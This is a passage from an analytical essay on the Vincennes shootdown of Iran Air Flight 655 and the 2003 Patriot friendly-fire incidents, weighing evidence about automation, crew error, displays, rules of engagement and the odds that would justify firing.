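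The remote control indicator probably displayed a genuine reply from the range an operator had chosen, and a person then connected it with the wrong aircraft. But the design made that mistake easy. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the range setting follow the selected track, and that it review how it trained operators to use the device. This fits poorly with the automation prediction, because the misleading reading came from the part of the system that operators adjusted by hand, while the computers that automatically matched replies to tracks did so correctly. The design change Fogarty suggested would also add automation.

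The Mode II reply may not have been the first reason the crew identified the plane as an F-14. Several people remembered hearing, soon after take-off, that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, but the man on duty there denied it. Fogarty thought that the room probably had raised the first alarm, and that in any case the others believed it had, which gave the identification an authority it did not deserve. If he was right, the reply reinforced a suspicion the crew already had.

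After the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on details of air tracks, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. A Mode III reply can't rule out a fighter, but it should have lowered his confidence. This is the closest the recordings and testimony come to matching the operator-trust prediction, because an operator accepted one reading from a machine and his colleagues kept relying on it after a second reading failed to support it.

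### Altitude and the large screens

Each symbol on the four large screens had a line showing the contact's course and speed, and an operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters, such as "F-14". Only the console read-outs showed altitude as it changed.

Fogarty explained this kind of gap by saying that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones primarily for the open ocean. In the Gulf, where more than 1,000 commercial flights passed each week, he considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless. The crew also had much less time in the Strait of Hormuz, because the airfield was within a few minutes' flight of the ship. This is at least consistent with the untested-conditions prediction, although it concerns what designers chose to display and has little to do with software errors.

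One of the screens may also have misled the officers by showing the civilian airway as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was between three and four miles west of the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers counted this against the aircraft because the airliners he had seen kept to the centre line. Crowe thought the position proved little either way, since an attacker might use an air corridor as cover. A wider band on the map might have made the deviation look less suspicious, but Rogers's experience would still have given him a reason to suspect the aircraft.

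Rogers's own screen had been set to show the area within 16 miles, which suited the fight with the gunboats. Someone expanded the range to 64 miles before the air engagement, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and had ordered the inquiry, wrote that Rogers kept his attention on the boats. Rogers therefore depended on the voice circuits for the aircraft's altitude.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design and give crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe went further after he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia. He wanted the screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also asked for more work on how the displays could support rapid decisions. He made these requests even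 though he said in the same document that Aegis had performed as designed.

### Why people reported a descent

The altitudes Rogers heard over the internal circuit were correct until 06:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. He called out whenever there was a gap on the circuit because he feared the senior officers were forgetting the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

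Three other crew members supported him, but Crowe was not sure they had reached this conclusion independently. One man who remembered hearing that the aircraft had dropped worked at a console with no altitude display. The shouting was on circuits 15 and 16, which are not on the inquiry's list of circuits the ship recorded. The wording and timing of these reports are therefore known mostly from testimony.

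Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his display. The figures make this quite believable. During the last minute the range fell from about 15 miles to 9, while the altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000. Anyone who took the range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would think the aircraft was losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile, which is how Crist described the false reports. The coordinator himself remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

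The inquiry gave more weight to stress. Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They arrived after the hearings had ended and suggested scenario fulfillment, in which a person unconsciously bends new information to fit an expected course of events. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings. In such a state, they wrote, "the mind may reject incongruent data". Crist considered this the most reasonable explanation. Fogarty was more cautious and said stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

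Scenario fulfillment fits much of the evidence, including the coordinator's indifference to the second IFF reply. It also resembles Borning's story of a night in 1956 when officers interpreted swans and a routine naval exercise as parts of a Soviet offensive. But it is nearly impossible to check in a single case, and to some extent it only names the mistake without explaining it. It is also compatible with the simpler explanation, since a man who expects an aircraft to dive may be more likely to mistake a falling number for its altitude.

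Two officers were in a position to correct the coordinator, whatever had misled him. One was the anti-air warfare coordinator, but he thought this officer was inexperienced and weak, and in practice took over the lead himself. The other was the senior air warfare officer, who also handled radio reports to other commanders about both the boats and the aircraft. Fogarty thought this work had reduced the senior officer's ability to judge the track independently. The senior officer passed the false report of a descent on to Rogers without looking at his own read-out. Fogarty recommended that the Vincennes strengthen the anti-air warfare coordinator's position and relieve the senior officer of radio duties.

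### "It functioned as designed"

Before the Navy published its report, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that blamed the crew for misreading the radar data under the pressure of combat. The final report called Aegis's performance excellent and said that "it functioned as designed". Fogarty's remark that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data comes from the same opinion.

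The tapes strongly support the first claim in a narrow sense. The radar measured the climb correctly, and the computers attached the right civilian code to the track. The correct altitude was available on the consoles while crew members were reporting something else. Nearly all of this evidence counts against the view that Aegis miscalculated and misled the captain.

The claim about relying on the system alone is harder to assess, and Fogarty's "might" is appropriate. A captain who looked only at the data would have seen an aircraft with a Mode III code, above 12,000 feet and still climbing, but also getting closer. The label would not have reassured him, because the crew had entered the track as an F-14 and, before that, as an assumed enemy. The data on the screens already included human judgments, so he had no purely mechanical picture to trust.

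Smith's argument about specifications also applies here, since a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still suit the situation badly. Crowe partly conceded this when he wrote that the strengths of Aegis, such as its long-range radar, could be severely eroded close to an airfield on land. He blamed geography rather than the system, but a cruiser in the Gulf had to work with that geography, and his own proposals for the displays imply that better design could have helped. The recordings therefore count against the stronger form of the automation prediction, that the weapon itself would make a grave error, but are consistent with the weaker form, that it would make such an error by its crew more likely.

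### The disagreement between Crist and Crowe

The importance of the displays depends on how much the false report of a descent influenced Rogers, and the officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about this. In his endorsement, signed on 5 August, Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but stressed that the senior air warfare officer could have disproved it with a glance. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named this officer as Commander Lustig. Fogarty had recommended no action against anyone, but Crist gave the officer a letter of censure for failing to verify what he told the captain.

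Crowe found the misreading of altitude the most puzzling error, but on 18 August he wrote that it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that the aircraft, at about 13,000 feet and nine miles away, was still low enough to attack. It had left a military airfield and ignored every warning, and Rogers was already in a gunfight and had very little time left. Crowe also did not think the mistaken Mode II reply was critical. Without it the track would still have been an assumed enemy, and Iranian fighters had sent no IFF replies when they threatened American ships that April. He recommended withdrawing the censure, and Carlucci withdrew it the next day.

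The timeline partly supports Crowe. Rogers heard correct altitudes until 06:53:45 and turned the key 20 seconds later. The inquiry's summary puts his decision between 06:53:30 and 06:54, so he may have been close to deciding before the first false report reached him. Even a correct report might not have reassured him, since Fogarty thought a warship was likely to rule out an aircraft as a threat only if it was above 25,000 feet.

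On the other hand, Rogers had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, because a piece of evidence was missing. This suggests he was still weighing what he heard. A clear report that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet and climbing might have made him hesitate again. Crowe himself wanted the large screen to show "ascending" or "descending", which makes most sense if that information can change a decision.

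The recordings show which tracks many of the operators had selected, but not what those operators looked at. They don't show which tracks Captain Rogers and his two closest advisers had selected, because the analysts could not extract the data from the display system that served their consoles. The only evidence of what Rogers had in front of him when he turned the firing key is what he and the men around him said afterwards.

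## Competing explanations of the Vincennes shootdown

People began to explain the shootdown well before anyone had analysed the ship's tapes. The first widely publicised explanation was that the computers were at fault. People later blamed the ship's organisation, the strain of combat, the displays, the captain, his orders or Iran. Several of these explanations can be true together, but they account for different errors, and some would apply equally to a ship with hardly any computers.

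### Blaming the computers in July 1988

On 11 July 1988, eight days after the shootdown, the Washington Post reported that computer-generated mistakes might be its root cause. *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1988) carried a long extract the same day. Senior officials being briefed on the disaster told the Post that Aegis could deduce whether an unseen aircraft was friend or foe and display the answer in words. They said the program could not handle the ambiguities of this flight and reached the wrong conclusion, which Captain Rogers believed. The Post suggested that the passengers might be the first people killed by "artificial intelligence", which it defined as letting machines make deductions and recommendations.

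The officials were wrong about the central fact, because a crew member had put the label "F-14" on the screen. Had they been right, the case would have confirmed both the automation prediction and the operator-trust prediction. The Post also treated the aircraft's descent as established. Officers with combat experience saw the descent as a reason to doubt that this was an attack, since it had brought the plane within easy reach of the ship's weapons.

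AIList Digest (1988), an online forum for artificial intelligence researchers, printed the argument that followed under the heading "does AI kill?". Ken Lee, who had posted the Post's story, asked whether anyone should use artificial intelligence for life-and-death decisions. Most of the replies rejected the premise. Bill O'Farrell of Syracuse University thought a program that matched radar and transponder data to the words "friend" or "foe" was probably just doing a table lookup, and warned that the military might have its own reasons for blaming a machine. Ted Jardine, writing from Boeing, thought calling Aegis artificial intelligence was ridiculous, and claimed a properly built intelligent system would have shown how tentative its conclusion was.

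The more useful exchange was about how a captain should treat a computer's advice. James King of the computer company NCR saw little difference between a program that interprets radar signals and a trained person who does so, since the commander has to weigh the advice either way. John Ockerbloom of Yale replied that in a crisis he would have no time to find out how a program had reached its answer, so if he were experienced he would trust his own judgment instead. The critics of the 1980s had expected this lack of time to make people accept the machine's answer. The Vincennes incident could not settle the disagreement, because Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft for Rogers.

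Parnas was more careful than the Post. In the *RISKS-FORUM Digest* of 8 July 1988, he complained that the San Francisco Chronicle had misquoted him on the shootdown. He had told the reporter that nobody should expect a system designed mainly against low, fast missiles to tell one kind of aircraft from another. In his view, if the crew had taken a "threat" warning to mean that the computer had identified a military aircraft, the error was theirs. He added that nobody yet knew which data the crew had used and that the Aegis software "might not even have been involved".

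This has held up better than most of what people wrote that week. His argument was weaker when he called it ludicrous that people who couldn't tell an F-14 from an Airbus were promising software to distinguish Soviet warheads from decoys. By his own account, Aegis was not designed to tell aircraft apart, so its failure to do so is poor evidence of what programmers could achieve if they tried.

Some contributors to RISKS wanted to keep politics out of the discussion. Gary Chapman, the executive director of CPSR, replied in the same issue that the risk of some systems comes almost entirely from combining the technology with its political setting. A missile shield would be nearly harmless if it never had to face hostile warheads, and the reliability of a ship's radar matters so much because the ship is in a combat zone. He concluded that engineers were entitled to ask whether a system belonged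 in that setting at all. Herb Lin, who ran an online forum on arms, went further three days later. He argued that the armed forces had known for 20 years that identifying aircraft was very hard, and that if they sent ships into an area where weapons would be fired, one would eventually destroy an innocent target. He thought the details of this error didn't matter because the next one would have a different cause.

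Lin's argument is plausible, but it competes with the automation prediction rather than supporting it. It implies that navies with much simpler equipment will also shoot down airliners. It cannot explain why the Vincennes fired on this aircraft when other ships had patrolled the Gulf for a year without hitting an airliner.

By the following May, the discussion in RISKS had turned to people and displays. Matt Jaffe had suggested that Aegis might have kept showing an old Mode II code after the airliner stopped sending one. Steve Philipson, who had read the declassified inquiry, replied in *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1989) that this did not fit the record, since each new reply had appeared with the current altitude. He also noted that several people told Rogers the aircraft was descending, but they were basically all repeating one junior man. Philipson thought a clearer display might have made the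 error less likely, but doubted that any system could work among civilian aircraft in a battle without some risk of such an accident.

### Rochlin's argument that the ship failed as a system

Gene Rochlin, who studied organisations at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that the equipment had worked, but he thought praising Aegis for this was like saying an operation had succeeded although the patient died. He believed the ship had failed as a whole, whichever part made the last mistake.

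Rochlin explained the failure with a distinction between control and management that he borrowed from the political scientist Martin Landau. Control here means feeding correct information into a model that covers every possibility and correcting events until they match the plan. Management means acting without full knowledge and adjusting as you learn, the way an outfielder does when he drifts back under a fly ball. Rochlin thought expensive, centralised weapons pushed crews towards control. A crew trained this way would be ready for an enemy who tried to confuse its sensors, but would have little practice asking whether it had misunderstood the whole situation.

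He preferred the arrangement on aircraft carriers, where he had watched crews train. The tactical action officer on a carrier drew on several sources to build up his own picture of the battle. On the Vincennes, he argued, Aegis was at the centre, the tactical action officer had become one more input to it, and the captain mainly decided whether to let the system fire.

Some of the evidence fits Rochlin's explanation fairly well. Once the crew had decided that the aircraft was an F-14, hardly anyone considered another explanation, and the one suggestion that it was a commercial flight had no effect. But Rogers had chosen part of the arrangement that Rochlin blames on the technology. For the Gulf, he had moved the main responsibility for air defence from the anti-air warfare coordinator to a more senior officer beside him. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, this left the coordinator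 acting largely as a console operator, and General Crist thought that giving the post to an inexperienced man had deprived the ship of a double check. An Aegis cruiser with the usual organisation and an experienced coordinator might have caught the mistake. Rochlin had also seen the carriers only in training and exercises, so he couldn't know how their crews would have coped in a gunfight.

### What the frigate Sides did differently

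Rochlin's most striking evidence comes from the frigate Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had much less advanced equipment. Its crew tracked the same airliner and did not consider it a threat. Rochlin wrote that the low-technology system had identified the aircraft correctly in precisely the same circumstances in which the high-technology system had failed to.

Commander David Carlson of the Sides gave a more complicated account. David Evans, a retired Marine officer and severe critic of Rogers, reported it at length in *USS Vincennes Case Study*. When Carlson first heard of the aircraft, his tactical action officer told him that the Vincennes had designated it an F-14. Carlson had a missile radar pointed at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but it kept coming. He saw that it was climbing, fairly slow, and sending out no radar signals, and he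 knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. He therefore decided that it was not a threat, but he still thought it was an F-14.

Some of Carlson's crew on the Sides correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner from its civilian code, and took it for a "haj" flight, the crews' term for one carrying pilgrims. According to the inquiry's timeline, they told the tactical action officer at 06:51 Greenwich time, three minutes before the Vincennes fired, but he did not recall hearing it. At 06:53 the Sides read out the code, 6760, in its own radio warning to the aircraft. Carlson did not learn that his men had recognised an airliner until the missiles were in flight or had already hit. The Sides was less automated than the Vincennes but had much the same problem, because the correct information was on a display and did not reach the captain.

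Memories aboard the Sides were not very reliable either. Its tactical action officer remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots as it left Bandar Abbas. The Vincennes's tapes show it at 2,500 feet and 232 knots at the point where the inquiry placed this observation.

Both crews also missed the same hint that the aircraft was not a fighter. It again did not react when the Vincennes had it illuminated with radar at about 20 miles, and airliners do not normally carry equipment that would warn them of this.

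The two ships' circumstances were not exactly the same, and Rochlin conceded later in his paper that the Sides was a less attractive target and under less pressure. It was not exchanging fire with gunboats. The airliner was crossing in front of it instead of coming towards it, and Carlson told the inquiry that this was one reason he saw no threat. The Sides also used automation, since a data link gave Carlson virtually the same picture that Rogers had on his large screens, including the wrong label. The comparison shows that a captain could use the available data to doubt that the airliner was attacking, but it can't separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of being shot at.

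The frigate Montgomery would make a better comparison, because it was in the gunfight and had no Aegis, but its radar never picked up the airliner. This gives some support to Rochlin's remark that the shootdown might never have happened without Aegis, since a crew can't fire at an aircraft it hasn't detected. It is a weak argument for simpler radar, though, because that crew also couldn't defend itself if the aircraft attacked.

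The Sides also provides unexpected evidence for the operator-trust prediction. When Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would fire at 20 miles, he reviewed his own reasoning and began to doubt it. He recalled thinking that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, so "He must know something I don't know." In Bahrain, Rear Admiral Less had no usable data link to check the track himself when he agreed to the engagement. Fogarty listed Less's confidence in Rogers and in Aegis among the reasons Less agreed.

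The clearest signs of deference to Aegis therefore come from people outside the Vincennes who could not see its consoles. They deferred because the ship was reputed to have better information than they did, and because they trusted its captain. The critics had expected people to accept a wrong answer on a screen, but had not considered that a commander elsewhere might accept a human error because he assumed it was based on information from a very good computer.

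### Stress, displays and the airline timetable

On 6 October 1988 five psychologists chosen through the American Psychological Association testified to the House Armed Services Committee. According to Rochlin, much of their evidence was about making decisions under stress, and they complained that the Office of Naval Research and other agencies had not supported enough research on it. They had a professional interest in saying so, though the Navy later paid for such research. They also argued that "operator error" no longer explained accidents with such complex equipment. One of them spoke of a "glass cockpit" syndrome, named after aircraft in which computer screens have replaced the old dials.

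Stress can explain why a trained man misread a number he would normally have read correctly, but not why other men in the same dark, noisy room read the altitude correctly and broadcast it in the radio warnings. Rochlin objected that stress is no excuse, because battle is stressful and warship designers ought to plan for it. He found no evidence that the Vincennes was under more stress than expected for a ship fighting in strange waters. His criticism of the Navy is fair, but it applies to a ship with any level of automation.

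Poor displays help explain why the false report of a descent spread, but not how it began, because the man who made the report had the correct altitude on his own console.

In *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, Scott Shuger, a former naval officer who had served in the Gulf, looked for the cause in ordinary procedure. He pointed out that nobody had written the day's airline flights on the status boards or entered them in the computers, so a crew member had to search through hundreds of pages after the aircraft appeared on radar. He also claimed that nobody in the area had taken an interest in scheduled traffic before then, which conflicts with Fogarty's finding that the ship's decision-makers regularly reviewed the schedules.

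The flight list for that day supports his main point. It had Flight 655 leaving Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 09:50 local time and no other airliner leaving until 12:40. A sailor could have used it to work out by hand that an aircraft taking off at 10:17 was either a late Flight 655 or not a scheduled airliner. If this was the decisive failure, the ship needed better preparation and perhaps a little more automation, which is not what the critics of the 1980s had in mind.

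### The reused track number

Rogers's explanation for the reports of a descent does involve the computers. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while the Sides tracked it as 4131. When Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, it automatically kept 4131 and dropped 4474, which other ships could then use. In a rebuttal printed with Evans's case study, Rogers wrote that a unit in the Gulf of Oman had assigned 4474 to an American carrier aircraft that was descending and speeding up. A sailor who had not noticed the change and asked the computer about 4474 would have received accurate data about the carrier aircraft instead of the airliner.

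The tapes support part of this. At 06:52 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was another aircraft, then 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but its recorded speed never went much above 385. Neither of the inquiry's explanations, scenario fulfillment and a confusion of range with altitude, accounts for a remembered speed so close to the other aircraft's. The timing is also suggestive, because some of the crew remembered the descent beginning when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, roughly where it was when the operator selected 4474.

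Other details fit badly. The operator's console would have shown track 4474 110 miles to the south-east, while the airliner was about 20 miles to the north. People remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet, not 11,900. Most importantly, the false reports that reached Rogers after 06:53:45 came from the tactical information coordinator, who gave the airliner's range with them. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest. It might have suggested a descent, but the coordinator can hardly have been reading from it in the last 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key.

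The inquiry's timeline shows that the track number 4474 belonged to two aircraft, one after the other, as Rogers claimed. Fogarty's report is often taken to rule the hypothesis out because it found no "track crossover" on the data link, but that finding meant only that two aircraft had not carried the number 4131 at the same time.

Evans raised a better objection. Before the airliner came within 20 miles, Rogers had already decided to shoot, so a track that appeared on his screens only at that point could not have influenced him. But Rogers then waited more than a minute before firing, and something he heard in that time could still have affected the final decision.

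In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), Air Force captain Kristen Dotterway statistically compared the recorded altitudes, ranges and speeds with those the crew remembered. She concluded that the figures supported Rogers and that stress had mattered less than the inquiry thought. In her view, the main failure was that the crew did not distinguish between two aircraft and had no working feedback to correct the mistake. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the same school, again raised the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

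Dotterway worked from the unclassified report, the record of a Senate hearing and interviews with Rogers, so her thesis is not independent confirmation. A statistical match between people's memories and the data for track 4474 can't show that those people had 4474 on their consoles. The inquiry recorded only one operator selecting it, for five seconds.

If the hypothesis were right, it would be the best evidence in the case for the automation prediction. No part would have broken, and the software would have met its specification. An automatic feature meant to prevent confusion would have changed an aircraft's track number during an engagement, and another ship would have reused the old number within minutes. Perrow had described harmless events combining in this way. The hypothesis may well explain the false speed, but it probably doesn't explain the last report Rogers heard, that the aircraft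 was descending.

### The criticism of Captain Rogers

In September 1989 Carlson criticised Rogers in the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989) reported his view that the cruiser had probably provoked the battle with the gunboats. The ship's aggressiveness had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser". The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quoted his guess that the crew "felt a need to prove the viability of Aegis" in the Gulf. If he was right, having an impressive new weapon may have made the crew more eager to fight, the kind of social effect of technology that worried Chapman.

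Evans traced the nickname to 2 June 1988, the second day of the Vincennes's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, which Evans considered lawful. Rogers brought his cruiser close and ordered the Sides to fall in behind the Iranian frigate. Robert Hattan, then captain of the Sides, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain removed the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off. Evans noted that the inquiry never mentioned the episode.

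He also argued that Rogers largely created the emergency of 3 July himself. It began when the Vincennes's helicopter reported gunfire from Iranian boats. The pilot had orders to stay at least four miles from them and admitted under oath that he had gone closer. Rogers then headed north at top speed. He asked for permission to fire at 06:39 and received it at 06:41. The inquiry's summary says he asked after two boats had turned towards the American ships, but Admiral Crowe told Congress in 1992 that they had turned at 06:42. By then the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters.

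Crowe testified because Newsweek had just published "Sea of Lies", a cover story by John Barry and Roger Charles. He called its charges of a cover-up patently false and its evidence slim, but conceded that the tapes showed the cruiser crossing into Iranian waters.

Rogers answered that he had judged the boats hostile while his ship was still in international waters, and that the law of self-defence allowed him to enter Iranian waters. He thought Carlson was relying on hindsight, and that if Carlson had understood the situation so well at the time, he should have told Rogers, his commander. Carlson partly accepted this and regretted not pressing for another check of the aircraft's identification codes.

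The timing of the boats' turn is strong evidence against the official account of the gunfight, because it comes from the ship's own tapes and from an officer who was defending Rogers. The timing also helps explain why the ship was so close to the airfield, why Rogers was watching the boats instead of the aircraft, and why he had so little time. The airliner might have survived if the ship had approached more slowly or not at all, even with Aegis and its crew performing exactly as they did.

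Rogers's temperament explains less about the misidentification. His crew wrongly told him that the plane was an F-14 and that it was descending, and he held his fire when it was 20 miles away. A more cautious captain in the same fight, with the same reports, might still have fired. Carlson was more cautious and also mistakenly believed the plane was an F-14, but nobody told him it was diving.

### Iran's share of the blame

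Fogarty thought Iran must share responsibility for the shootdown because it let an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe held Iran principally responsible. He called it unconscionable to ignore American warnings about flying in the Gulf, and especially reprehensible to let an airliner take off into a gunfight. But he also thought the airliner's crew had probably not been told of the fight.

Evans asked how the pilot or the controllers could have known about the battle. Although Iranian boats had been harassing merchant ships since early morning, the cruiser opened fire only four minutes before the airliner took off. Crowe's argument also assumed that the Iranians had started the battle, which is less certain now than it seemed in August 1988.

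The complaint about the radio has more substance. Rogers cited the International Civil Aviation Organization's finding that Iran Air crews in the Gulf had been required since September 1986 to monitor the civilian distress frequency at all times. But the chief of Iran's air force told reporters that American challenges were so frequent that pilots usually ignored them. If so, silence was weak evidence of an attack, because an ordinary airliner would often be silent too. Iran's conduct explains why the aircraft was there and perhaps why it didn't answer. Rochlin thought that dwelling on Iran's conduct drew attention away from how the ship mistook an airliner for a fighter.

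### The rules after the Stark and the odds of a mistake

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark by mistake, killing 37 of its crew. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may use force. In Crowe's summary, captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and crews. Rogers denied that the rules were murky or encouraged hair-trigger shooting, but when he asked himself whether they favoured protecting American lives, he answered "Absolutely!"

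Rochlin contrasted the Stark's officers, who had overlooked a real threat, with those on the Vincennes, who projected one onto a harmless aircraft. Rules that make the first error rarer will make the second more common unless identification also improves.

The rules American ships followed in the Gulf don't explain the shootdown by themselves. In the month before it, ships following the same rules issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. None of those ships shot down an airliner, but on 8 June the frigate Halyburton told a British Airways flight to turn, and its pilot obeyed and had a near miss with another airliner.

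How sure should a captain be? Clifford Johnson raised this in RISKS only four days after the shootdown. He asked what odds justified declaring a blip on the radar hostile when it might be a commercial flight, and whether 51 to 49 would do. He gave no formula, but a simple one follows if every life counts equally. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is an attacker, S the number of sailors it would kill, and C the number of civilians aboard if it is an airliner. Firing costs (1 − p) × C lives on average and holding fire costs p × S, so the captain should fire only if

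p > C / (C + S).

The threshold is 290/327, or 89%, with 290 people on the airliner and 37 sailors at risk, the number who died on the Stark. If the attacker would kill everyone on a cruiser with a crew of about 360, the threshold falls to 45%. The exact crew size matters little, since 330 would give 47% and 400 would give 42%.

The chance that an attack would succeed matters much more. If an attacker had only a one-in-ten chance of killing all 360 sailors, the expected loss would be 36 and the threshold would rise back to 89%. The threshold also depends on how a captain values his own crew. If he expected a loss like the Stark's but gave each sailor ten times the weight of a civilian, he could fire at 44%. Johnson thought that civilians should be given more weight than sailors, because armed forces exist to protect civilians.

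The formula leaves out a third possibility, that the aircraft is a fighter with no intention of attacking. Shooting one down would kill two people, few enough to ignore here. The captain should then fire only if the chance that the aircraft is attacking is more than C/S times the chance that it is an airliner. C/S is nearly 8 if 37 sailors are at risk, and 0.8 if all 360 are.

Crowe did not think the mistaken F-14 identification was critical, but a calculation of expected deaths suggests that it should have mattered a great deal. If a captain is 95% sure the aircraft is a fighter and thinks one fighter in ten would attack and sink his ship, holding fire would lead to 34 deaths on average and shooting to about 15, so he should shoot. If he instead thinks the aircraft is equally likely to be a fighter or an airliner, holding fire would lead to 18 deaths on average and shooting to 145. Shooting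 would then be the better choice only if he believed that more than four fighters in five would attack and sink his ship.

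## What the official inquiries found about the Patriot shootdowns

The Vincennes's crew mislabelled an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. In both Patriot shootdowns the computer labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, so these cases test the automation prediction more directly. However, there is much less evidence about them. Instead of a ship's tapes, it consists of a six-page British summary, some short American statements, press reports and the summary of a report that the Pentagon classified.

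### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry while the US Army investigated separately, and the two shared information. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The ministry mentioned no recording from the Patriot battery. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reported that the physicist Theodore Postol had inferred that the battery's recorder was not running. If he was right, the account of what the Patriot crew saw depends mainly on their own testimony.

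The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack, and its crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the anti-radiation missile symbol appeared. They had a minute to respond and could decide for themselves how, because the rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire in self-defence.

The board found that Patriot's computer marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and missing IFF reply. The computer's flight-profile criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

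This resembles Smith's story of the early-warning radar that picked up the rising moon. As far as the board reported, the program did what its specification required, and the specification did not distinguish an attacking missile from a friendly aircraft coming in to land with a dead transponder. But the board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The other Tornado in the pair got home, presumably after a similar descent, which suggests that the broad criteria were dangerous mainly for aircraft that did not reply.

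The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode IV IFF equipment before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought the power supply had most likely failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but they could not show him whether the equipment was working. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no reason to follow them because they believed theirs was working.

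The Patriot crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their equipment for sending Mode IV queries worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode I, which all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered a Mode I query either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF.

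The crew could also have waited. The Tornado's flight path was about to change, and the board thought the computer would probably then have reclassified it. But waiting is frightening for a crew that thinks a missile is coming at its radar, and their training had favoured speed, concentrated on generic threats and spent little time on false alarms. The crew followed a computer that was wrong, as the operator-trust prediction requires, but they had almost no contrary evidence to ignore. The case is therefore better evidence of how little control they had than of how much they trusted the computer.

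The US and British governments emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) said that no single cause was to blame. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the transponder, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

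These accounts are compatible, but the American one doesn't explain why an aircraft that sends no identification signal should be mistaken for a missile. The finding that the crew broke no rules also reflects badly on the rules, because it means that better discipline in the control station would not have saved the two allied airmen.

### The F-16 near Najaf

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery, as the Tornado had wrongly seemed about to do. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery's radar, about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to a Fox News report of Central Command's first statement.

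The pilot's warning equipment correctly detected that a radar was tracking him. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, he mistook it for the radar of an enemy missile system. He made the decision to fire on his own, and neither Central Command nor the press reported how long he had to decide or whether he could have asked a controller about the radar.

It is less clear what the battery's crew were doing. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the system on automatic to take cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS that everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack, but he was describing the moment after the F-16's missile exploded. The 2003 report may therefore have the events in the wrong order,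 unless the crew had already taken cover from something else.

If the crew really had left the controls, the pilot may have prevented a third shootdown. But a radar lock often didn't lead to a launch. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, in which an F-16 pilot complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis". Since the battery never fired, the incident is weak evidence about what its computer or its operators would have done next. It shows more clearly that a person can attack his own side even when his instrument reading is correct.

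### The Hornet near Karbala

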